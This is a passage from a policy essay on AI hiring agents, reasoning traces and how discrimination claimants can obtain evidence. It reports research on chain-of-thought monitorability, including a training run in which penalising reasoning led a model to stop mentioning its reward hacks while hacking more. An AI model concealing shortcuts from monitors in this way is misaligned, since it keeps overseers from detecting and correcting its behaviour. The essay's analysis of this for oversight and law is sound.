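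It also recommends saving full reasoning only for errors and a small random sample of successful requests. This would probably remove the career-gap trace before the deletion date. The agent opened the CV, scored it and sent the rejection without a technical error, so the company's software would count the request as a success. The surviving log would show the score and the rejection, and the employer's file would still contain "lack of recent experience".

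Another suggestion is to remove customers' names before storing anything, which protects privacy but makes it harder to test whether a name changed the decision.

tianpan.co describes the periods as emerging practice but gives no figures on how many companies follow them. It is good evidence that people who build agents have thought about lawsuits, and weak evidence of what employers do. An American employer that deleted its hiring traces after a few weeks could also break the federal and Californian record-keeping rules.

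Morrison Foerster, which advises employers, recommends the less drastic step of controlling how staff use AI. It says that abandoning AI is no longer realistic for many businesses. The firm reports that requests for AI evidence in workplace disputes are not yet widespread, though lawyers on both sides are working out how to obtain it. It tells employers to expect questions about managers' chatbot use when those managers testify before trial. It is mostly concerned with what managers type, because people are often franker with a chatbot than in an email.

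A firm can usually lawfully delete records on a regular schedule before any dispute arises, if no record-keeping rule applies. It can also usually have lawyers direct its bias tests, which is how Workday kept its results from the applicants. Both measures reduce what a claimant can find without changing how the agent treats her.

### Why providers hide the original trace

The large American providers have made reasoning harder to see. According to Amazon Web Services' guide *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, while the Claude 4 models return summaries. Since Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic's new models have returned no readable reasoning unless the customer asks for the summary. Anthropic says the main benefit of omitting the summary is that the answer begins to appear sooner.

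OpenAI hid the original traces from the start. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which introduced its first reasoning model, o1, gave user experience, competitive advantage and safety monitoring as reasons. Safety monitoring meant reading the traces for signs that a model was, for example, manipulating a user. For this to work, OpenAI could not train the model to make its reasoning comply with company policy or please customers. Without such training, the reasoning might contain things that OpenAI did not want customers to see, so it hid the traces.

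The software developer Simon Willison took "competitive advantage" to mean that OpenAI did not want rivals to train on its models' reasoning. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, he called the decision to hide the traces "a big step backwards" for people who build on these models, because they could no longer see how the model had dealt with a complicated prompt. OpenAI acknowledged that hiding the traces had disadvantages and said it had tried to make up for them by training the model to repeat useful ideas from the traces in its answers.

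Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* is more explicit about copying. It says the company encrypts reasoning to prevent distillation, the training of another model on a stronger model's output. According to Anthropic, distillation campaigns use thousands of fake accounts, and the copies can gain abilities useful for cyberattacks or weapons development without the original's safeguards. The paper also mentions that reasoning may contain private information, which someone could expose by sharing a transcript.

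Neither company mentions discrimination claims. Their reasons apply equally to uses unrelated to discrimination, such as help with a chess problem, so there is no need to assume a legal motive. OpenAI's reluctance to show customers "unaligned" reasoning may include some concern about liability, but that is a guess.

The protection against copying can still hinder a discrimination case. Customers used to be able to make Claude print an encrypted passage of its reasoning by editing the messages before it. Anthropic now blocks this on Claude Fable 5.2 for everyone, and on several other models for accounts created since the end of August 2026. Its software returns an error if the earlier messages have been changed.

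Suppose an expert wants to change the applicant's name in the first message and then resume the agent's work from halfway through. She would either get the error or have to drop the earlier reasoning. She could start again from the beginning with the new name, but she couldn't test how the original reasoning affected the later steps.

On some models, including Fable 5.2, encrypted reasoning now works only in the account that created it or a linked one. If an employer gave its encrypted files to the applicant's expert and she sent them to Anthropic from her own account, Anthropic's software would drop the reasoning and process the request without it. She would need the employer's cooperation or a court order even for the tests that remain possible.

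An employer that accepts the default settings therefore has no readable reasoning trace, whether or not it worries about lawsuits. A lawyer might advise against changing the defaults, but most employers would keep them without that advice.

### Can an instruction keep a trace clean?

A deployer might tell its agent not to mention family, pregnancy or sex in its reasoning. OpenAI and university researchers used more than 14,000 tasks to test whether models can follow this kind of instruction. In one task, a model had to answer a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" in its reasoning. The Decoder reports that when reasoning traces were 10,000 characters long, GPT-5.4 Thinking followed such instructions in 0.3% of them and GPT-5.2 Thinking in 0.2%.

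OpenAI calls this result good in the title of its own account, *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning is harder to fool if the model can't easily reshape that reasoning.

The result may not hold for every agent. Cheng (2026) points out in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Gemini 3.1 Pro is much better at controlling its reasoning than other models, and that even weaker Gemini models do better than OpenAI's. A note on one CV is also likely to be far shorter than 10,000 characters, which probably makes it easier to avoid a forbidden word.

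The employer's instruction to the agent would itself be a record that a claimant could request. "Do not consider whether an applicant has children" is an instruction to obey the law, but "Do not mention whether an applicant has children" looks like an attempt, in the employer's own words, to hide something. A careless manager might write "mention" and mean "consider", but a jury might not believe that.

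Even the lawful version may leave the decisions biased, as the warnings in Karvonen and Marks's prompts did.

### What happened when Google penalised the reasoning

Training can change a model's writing more thoroughly than an instruction can. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Google found this out by accident during one training run, when a penalty meant to discourage reward hacking also applied to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means getting a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task, for example by writing code that passes a test without solving the problem.

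Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) compares the beginning and end of this run, which was small and did not produce any released model:

- Words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning.
- Signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions became 26% more frequent.
- The share of reward hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

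If the number of hacks rose in proportion to the signs of hacking in the solutions, hacks that the model did not mention became about four times as common (1.26 × 36.4 ÷ 11.2), while those it did mention fell by only about a tenth. Anyone who judged the run by the words the model used would have thought the model was improving.

Google also looked at a comparable run in which the reasoning was no longer visible to the system that scored the model. In that run, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the beginning, so the penalty probably caused the change.

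When training penalizes a model for writing about a shortcut in its reasoning, the model can avoid the penalty by giving up the shortcut or by not mentioning it, but only the omission keeps the points the shortcut earned. OpenAI had already warned that models can learn to hide their intentions and keep misbehaving when their reasoning is strongly supervised. Without that supervision, its models often stated their intentions openly, with phrases such as "Let's hack".

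Google's result concerns shortcuts, and it may not carry over to discrimination. The shortcuts earned a reward, so training tended to preserve them. Marking down women with career gaps might earn no reward, though it would if a vendor trained its agent to match past hiring decisions that had favoured men. Even without such a reward, penalising only the wording of the model's reasoning puts little pressure on its decisions to change.

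If the vendor in the invented example trained its agent to remark on family a tenth as often, and the decisions stayed the same, the number of rejected women with such a remark in their traces would fall from 57 to about 6. An auditor who counted remarks would report an improvement of almost 90%, but sex would still count against 100 women.

The employer would also lose evidence of fairness. Before the training, a trace without a remark lowered the chance that sex had counted against the applicant from 10% to about 7%. Afterwards, sex counted against 97 of the about 994 women whose traces contained no remark, or just under 10%. A trace without a remark would then be almost worthless as evidence of fairness, though it might impress a jury that did not know about the training.

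An agent may also make fewer remarks about families because its vendor has removed the underlying bias. The only way to tell this apart from a model that is still biased but has learned to omit such remarks is to examine the agent's decisions.

### Standard reasons in Canadian visa cases

Firms can supply inoffensive sentences themselves instead of training a model to produce them. When Canadian immigration officers refused a visa, they used Chinook, the program at issue in *Mehrara v. Canada*, to choose from a list of ready-made reasons.

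A Canadian court reviewing a visa refusal normally asks whether the decision was reasonable, and it starts with the officer's written reasons. An explanation the officer wrote herself is more likely than a sentence picked from a list to show that she misread a bank statement or relied on a stereotype, because the listed sentence has to suit many applicants.

Other records might have shown more. Cen and colleagues explain that Chinook could influence officers by how it displayed applications, and that the display included a risk score from a separate algorithm. But the applicant did not get those records, which left largely the standard reasons and the application itself to review.

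Cen and colleagues describe the ready-made reasons as an efficiency feature, and officers who handle many applications have an obvious reason to want them. There is no evidence here that the government introduced them to avoid scrutiny, but the effect on the applicant was much the same as if it had.

An employer could do this with a screening agent by making it choose from ten approved reasons, which would include "lack of recent experience." The stated rationale given to the woman with the career gap would then no longer be in the agent's own words, and she would depend on the trace, if one existed, or on a rerun for evidence.

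### What employers did after 1964

Employers have changed their record-keeping in response to discrimination law before, mostly by writing more down. In *Equal Opportunity Law and the Construction of Internal Labor Markets* (1993), Frank Dobbin and colleagues studied 279 organisations and concluded that equal opportunity law was the main reason formal promotion systems spread after 1964. The statutes did not specify exactly how employers should comply, so personnel managers tried out procedures they thought judges would accept.

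Judges often accepted such procedures as a sign of fair treatment without asking whether they worked. In *When Organizations Rule* (2011), Lauren Edelman and colleagues examined about 1,000 federal discrimination decisions from 1965 to 1999 and found that this became more common over time.

Some of the procedures changed little. *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006), by Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly, followed 708 private workplaces over three decades. Diversity training and diversity evaluations for managers did least to increase the share of women and Black men in management, while making specific people or committees responsible for the results did more.

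These researchers studied procedures and their effects but did not count what managers stopped writing in their notes, so they cannot show that the law made managers less candid. But the history suggests that employers will continue to document what their agents do. They are more likely to keep neat rationales, audit certificates and action logs, which look good in court, than to keep the untidy reasoning.

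The comparison is also limited because we can't assume that penalizing a model for what it writes teaches it what a manager would learn. A manager who learns not to write about applicants' children at least learns that the law discourages considering them, and may start to judge applicants differently.

### Reasons to keep candid traces

Some legal rules also push employers to keep reasoning traces. Sanctions for destroying evidence deter an employer from deleting traces once it expects a lawsuit, and record-keeping rules may require it to keep those it already has. But neither requires it to turn reasoning on or get a readable copy from its provider.

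An honest defendant may also want the original text. If Guevara was telling the truth about ChatGPT, the chat she did not keep would have been Autofit's best evidence. In a hiring case, a trace that lists the qualifications an applicant lacked at least shows that the employer did not invent those reasons for rejection after the applicant sued.

If an employer keeps the helpful traces and deletes the others, a court could treat the selection as destruction of evidence, so the employer has to choose a retention policy before it knows what the agent will write. An employer that has tested its agent and found little bias has more reason to keep every trace than one that has never tested. If many employers kept everything, juries might become suspicious of those that did not, although most of those could innocently explain that they had used their provider's default settings.

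Developers themselves want candid traces, because they need to know what their agents are doing. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and answers. This is a strong reason not to penalise what the model writes in its reasoning, and Dragan and Popa cite the Gemini run as an example of why Google does not.

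But a monitor can read the trace while the agent works or soon afterwards, and the provider can then delete it. The provider can therefore get the candid reasoning it needs even if the employer that rejected the applicant never receives a readable copy.

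## Which rules would keep reasoning available without making candour costly?

An employer that asks for readable reasoning gets a record that a rejected applicant could use as evidence against it. It can usually avoid this by accepting its provider's default settings. Legislatures could require firms to keep the reasoning, or reduce the legal risk firms take when they look for bias and fix it. They could also give applicants ways to prove discrimination that depend less on what the agent wrote.

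| Rule | Effect on the claimant's proof | Effect on the firm's incentives |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory retention of traces | She can get the text about her own application | The firm may switch reasoning off or prefer bland text |
| Self-testing privilege | She loses the firm's test results but keeps the decision files | Testing is safer, if the firm corrects what it finds |
| Protection for later fixes | She can't use a fix to prove fault | Fixing the agent is slightly safer |
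| Confidential reporting | Little change in her own case | The firm can report a problem without handing over new evidence |
| Right to test the agent | She can measure whether her sex affects the decision | The firm gains less by deleting or sanitising traces |
| Presumption when records are missing | A gap in the records counts in her favour | The firm keeps more |

### Making firms keep the trace

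Several 2026 proposals address reasoning traces, but they concern AI safety or compliance with EU law, not discrimination claims. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* advises developers of agents to log reasoning traces, including the plans an agent rejected. In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) propose that AI developers show raw traces to qualified outsiders, such as governments and accredited researchers, but not to the public.

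A legislature could adapt this for discrimination cases by requiring the provider to show the applicant's trace to an expert under a confidentiality order. That would help when the employer holds only an encrypted copy. Confidential access has a precedent, since AI developers have already shared raw traces with METR on agreed terms.

Existing record-keeping rules mostly let firms decide what their records contain. Colorado's new statute requires deployers to keep the records "reasonably necessary to demonstrate compliance" for three years, according to the law firm Lathrop GPM. In July 2026 the EU postponed its logging duties for hiring and credit systems to December 2027, but the AI Act's right to an explanation has applied since August 2026. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, points out that for about sixteen months people can demand explanations while the Act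 requires nobody to keep the logs behind them. Even once the logging duties apply, the Act won't specify what those logs must contain.

A duty to keep traces also doesn't help if the employer switches reasoning off, or if training has made the text inoffensive. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) offers only non-binding advice that developers, all else equal, not train traces to "look nice". Davies and Bearman propose that developers publish faithfulness scores from before and after the later stages of training, which could expose the problem. They doubt that concern for reputation is enough to prevent it, because OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor and released the model anyway.

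Privacy is the most serious objection to mandatory retention. In *Leaky Thoughts* (2025), models told to replace sensitive details with placeholders still used at least one real detail in their reasoning between 19% and 78% of the time. An employer that kept every trace would therefore hold a lot of personal information, mostly about people who will never sue.

The retention period should therefore depend on how long people have to complain. Mahale wants records of an agent's decisions kept as long as the system's technical documentation, which the EU requires to be kept for ten years. An American job applicant normally has less than a year to file a charge, so for most of those ten years, keeping the records would add risk without helping her. A borrower has five years to sue under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, so lenders would need to keep records longer.

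Searching the records costs money too. In the copyright litigation against OpenAI, a judge refused to make *The New York Times* hand over logs of its own AI use. According to the Clark County Bar Association's *Discoverability of AI Data*, the judge estimated that checking more than 80,000 entries would take over 1,300 hours and cost more than $1 million. Much of that money would have gone to lawyers looking for privileged material, which routine screening traces should seldom contain. But firms may have to build new systems to assemble the record of one decision. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) reports that in regulated finance, without extra work, no agent framework produced a record good enough to support the reasons a lender must give a refused borrower.

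### Letting firms test themselves

American credit law has had a privilege for self-testing since the 1990s, and Counsel Stack's *Incentives for self-testing and self-correction* sets out a parallel provision for housing. Congress has not created one for employment. The CFPB's *§ 1002.15 Incentives for self-testing and self-correction* gives the conditions for lenders:

- The test is voluntary, and the lender designs and uses it to check its compliance with the credit statute.
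- It produces information that the lender could not get from its existing files, for example by sending in fictitious applicants.
- If the results show that a violation more likely than not occurred, the lender takes appropriate corrective action. This can mean changing a policy, and it includes a remedy for any real applicant whom the test identifies as a victim.
- The lender keeps the required records of the test, does not voluntarily disclose the results to applicants, agencies or the public, and does not use them in its defence.

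If the lender meets these conditions, neither an agency nor a borrower can obtain or use the results to prove a violation of the statute. Once a court has found a violation, they can use the results to determine the penalty or remedy.

The borrower can still learn that the lender ran a test, when, and by what method. She can also get the loan files and any document "reflecting the basis for a decision". A reasoning trace from her own application would almost certainly be such a document, but traces from fictitious applications may be privileged. A lender that only counted remarks in its existing traces could not claim this privilege, because the count would come from files it already had. Rerunning a real application under another name would probably qualify, because it produces new information.

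If Congress extended the privilege to hiring, the woman with the career gap could still use the reasoning trace as evidence, but not the employer's tests. An employer that found the bias in March and left it uncorrected all summer would lose the privilege. This would be better for her than attorney-client privilege, which protected Workday's tests and applies whether or not a company fixes the problems it finds.

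For the same reason, employers might not use it. Lenders can claim both privileges, and an article in the National Law Review recommends conducting bias audits through lawyers. An employer that already has unconditional protection gains little from a conditional privilege. To get the corrective action, a legislature would have to limit attorney-client privilege for routine bias tests, which lawyers would certainly oppose.

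The privilege can also shield wrongdoing that a firm has found and partly corrected. A lender that tests with fictitious applicants does not have to search its old files for real victims. In the invented example, the company could test its agent with made-up CVs, find the bias and rewrite the agent's instructions without telling any of the 100 women whose sex had counted against them.

Regulators faced this trade-off when they wrote the credit rule. BankersOnline explained that a narrow definition of a self-test would leave ordinary compliance audits exposed to examiners, while the regulators feared that a broad one might impede enforcement. The final rule excluded reviews of existing loan files from the definition. According to the Federal Reserve (1997), some commenters wanted lenders to be allowed to discard test records if they did not plan to claim the privilege, even when the test had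 found violations. The rule required lenders to keep the records for 25 months.

### Protecting later fixes

Suppose the employer rejects the woman in March and tells its agent in June to ignore career gaps. She wants the jury to hear about the new instruction because it suggests the employer thought something was wrong. Federal Rule of Evidence 407, which Counsel Stack's *Federal Rules of Evidence* reproduces, bars such evidence as proof of negligence or "culpable conduct" if the change would have made the earlier harm less likely. Without this rule, a firm might leave a danger in place to avoid appearing to admit fault.

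Courts have applied the rule beyond ordinary accidents. In *Maddox v. City of Los Angeles* (1986), the Ninth Circuit used it to exclude evidence of disciplinary proceedings that followed a death in police custody. A version written for automated decisions could expressly cover changes to a model or its instructions.

The protection would still be limited, because the rule doesn't prevent a claimant from obtaining the new instruction in discovery. A court can also admit it for other purposes, such as proving that a precaution was feasible when the employer disputes that it was. In a disparate impact case, the claimant could offer the new instruction as her less discriminatory alternative.

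A committee note in Justia's *2010 US Code* (2010) explains that the rule covers only changes made after the harm. If the June instruction didn't work and the agent rejected another woman in August, she could use the instruction to argue that the employer already knew about the problem.

The rule might hide evidence without producing many more repairs, because an employer whose agent rejects people every day already has a strong reason to repair it. The repair may also overwrite the version that made the disputed decision. A legislature could prevent this by excluding the repair from evidence only if the employer keeps a working copy of the old instructions.

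### Confidential reports

American pilots can report their own mistakes to a programme that NASA runs for the aviation regulator. NASA removes identifying details before it shares the reports, and the regulator generally does not use them to punish the pilots unless they involve an accident or a crime. A 2005 statute makes hospitals' reports to outside safety organisations privileged but leaves patients' medical records available.

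A similar body for AI could collect, from many employers, remarks like the one about starting a family. It might find that one model makes such remarks across employers, which no single employer could see from its own files. If the rule worked as it does for hospitals, applicants could still get the original trace, as patients can get their medical records.

But aviation has advantages that hiring lacks. Crashes become public, and a pilot who reports a hazard may be protecting his own life. A rejected applicant usually doesn't know that anything went wrong, and a confidential report wouldn't tell her.

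Bills in Colorado and Connecticut would instead have required companies to tell the attorney general if they found discrimination, according to Fortune (2024). Unions and academics worried that the government would rely too heavily on companies to report themselves. Such a requirement also gives companies a reason not to look for discrimination. Colorado's 2024 Act would have required developers to disclose known discrimination risks within 90 days, but its 2026 replacement dropped that duty, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. The original Act never took effect, so it provided no evidence of how well such reports would work.

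### A right to test the agent

Kim and Eisler's idea of sending fictitious applications to hiring software extends an old method from housing cases. In *Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman* (1982), the Supreme Court held that a Black tester could sue over false information about vacant apartments even if she never meant to rent one. Kim and Eisler also cite *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), in which a federal court found that creating fictitious profiles does not violate the main computer crime statute merely because it breaks a website's terms.

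Outside testers would need a lot of applications. Suppose the agent rejects about half of all CVs, and testers want an 80% chance of detecting a gap of five percentage points between women's and men's names. If they compare two separate groups of CVs, each group needs about

n ≈ 2 × 0.25 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,570

That is more than 3,000 invented people applying for one analyst's job. Matched pairs would reduce the number, but an employer might still notice, and the false applications could displace real ones. An expert with direct access to the agent could run the same test without either problem. Judges can already order such access in discovery. A statute could give a rejected applicant the same access before she sues, when she has the least evidence.

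This right would also weaken the incentive to hide reasoning, because an employer that deletes its agent's traces, or trains the agent to write harmless ones, would still have its decisions tested.

The test may come too late if the provider has withdrawn the model. Mahale lists what a firm must record to make a decision repeatable, including the model version, the software and hardware that ran it, what each tool returned, and the random numbers used to choose each word. The agent must not use tools with real effects during a rerun, or it might send the applicant a second rejection. Mahale says that preserving the randomness takes no extra effort at the design stage but is impossible to add afterwards. A rerun also needs the original model, so someone has to keep the old version running.

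In the career-gap example, repeated runs showed only that the chance that the woman's sex caused her rejection was between 23% and 84%. In principle, the recorded randomness could help determine whether it did, because an expert could replay that one decision with the original random numbers but a man's name.

In practice, the same random number can select a different word once the two versions of the text diverge. In Mahale's simulations, two branches sharing random numbers chose the same item 63% of the time with a vocabulary of 32, but 0.4% of the time with a vocabulary of 100,000, even though the branches differed by the same amount in both cases. A replay's result could therefore depend on how the software happens to order its vocabulary. Mahale has not tried the method on a live system, and a court would be safer using many ordinary reruns and accepting the wide range of results they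 produce.

A vendor could also cheat by giving testers a less biased version of the agent. The expert should first rerun a sample of old applications unchanged and check that the agent rejects them about as often as it originally did, according to the log.

### Who should lose when the records are missing?

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) considers a firm that says a person approves every external email. The mail system recorded an outgoing email, but the firm's authorisation log contains no approval for it. Under the paper's method, a claim can be undecidable when required evidence is missing. A court can't leave a lawsuit undecided, so its rules on the burden of proof determine who loses. At present, the claimant usually loses unless she can show that the employer destroyed the record to deprive her of it.

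Once a claimant shows a significant disparity, Alcorn would shift part of the burden to the employer, which would have to disclose more and help establish that its system is valid. Alcorn would also require logs and a new audit after any material change to the model, and would put safe harbours in the regulations. A legislature could add a presumption against an employer that cannot produce the records.

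It matters what courts presume. Suppose the company in the invented example had innocently lost all 1,000 traces, and courts presumed that each one mentioned family. Only 57 did, so the presumption would be false for about 94% of them. An employer could also easily avoid the presumption by keeping traces full of harmless phrases.

The presumption would be more useful if it applied when the employer can't provide a working version of the agent for testing. The court would presume that a test would have favoured the applicant, and the employer could rebut this with reliable tests run at the time. Requiring the applicant to show a disparity first, as Alcorn does, would protect some employers whose agents treat people equally. But a small employer cannot make OpenAI or Anthropic keep an old model running, so the presumption would count against it because of its supplier's decision. Legislatures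 would therefore have to give providers that sell models for hiring and lending some of the duty to keep old models available for testing.
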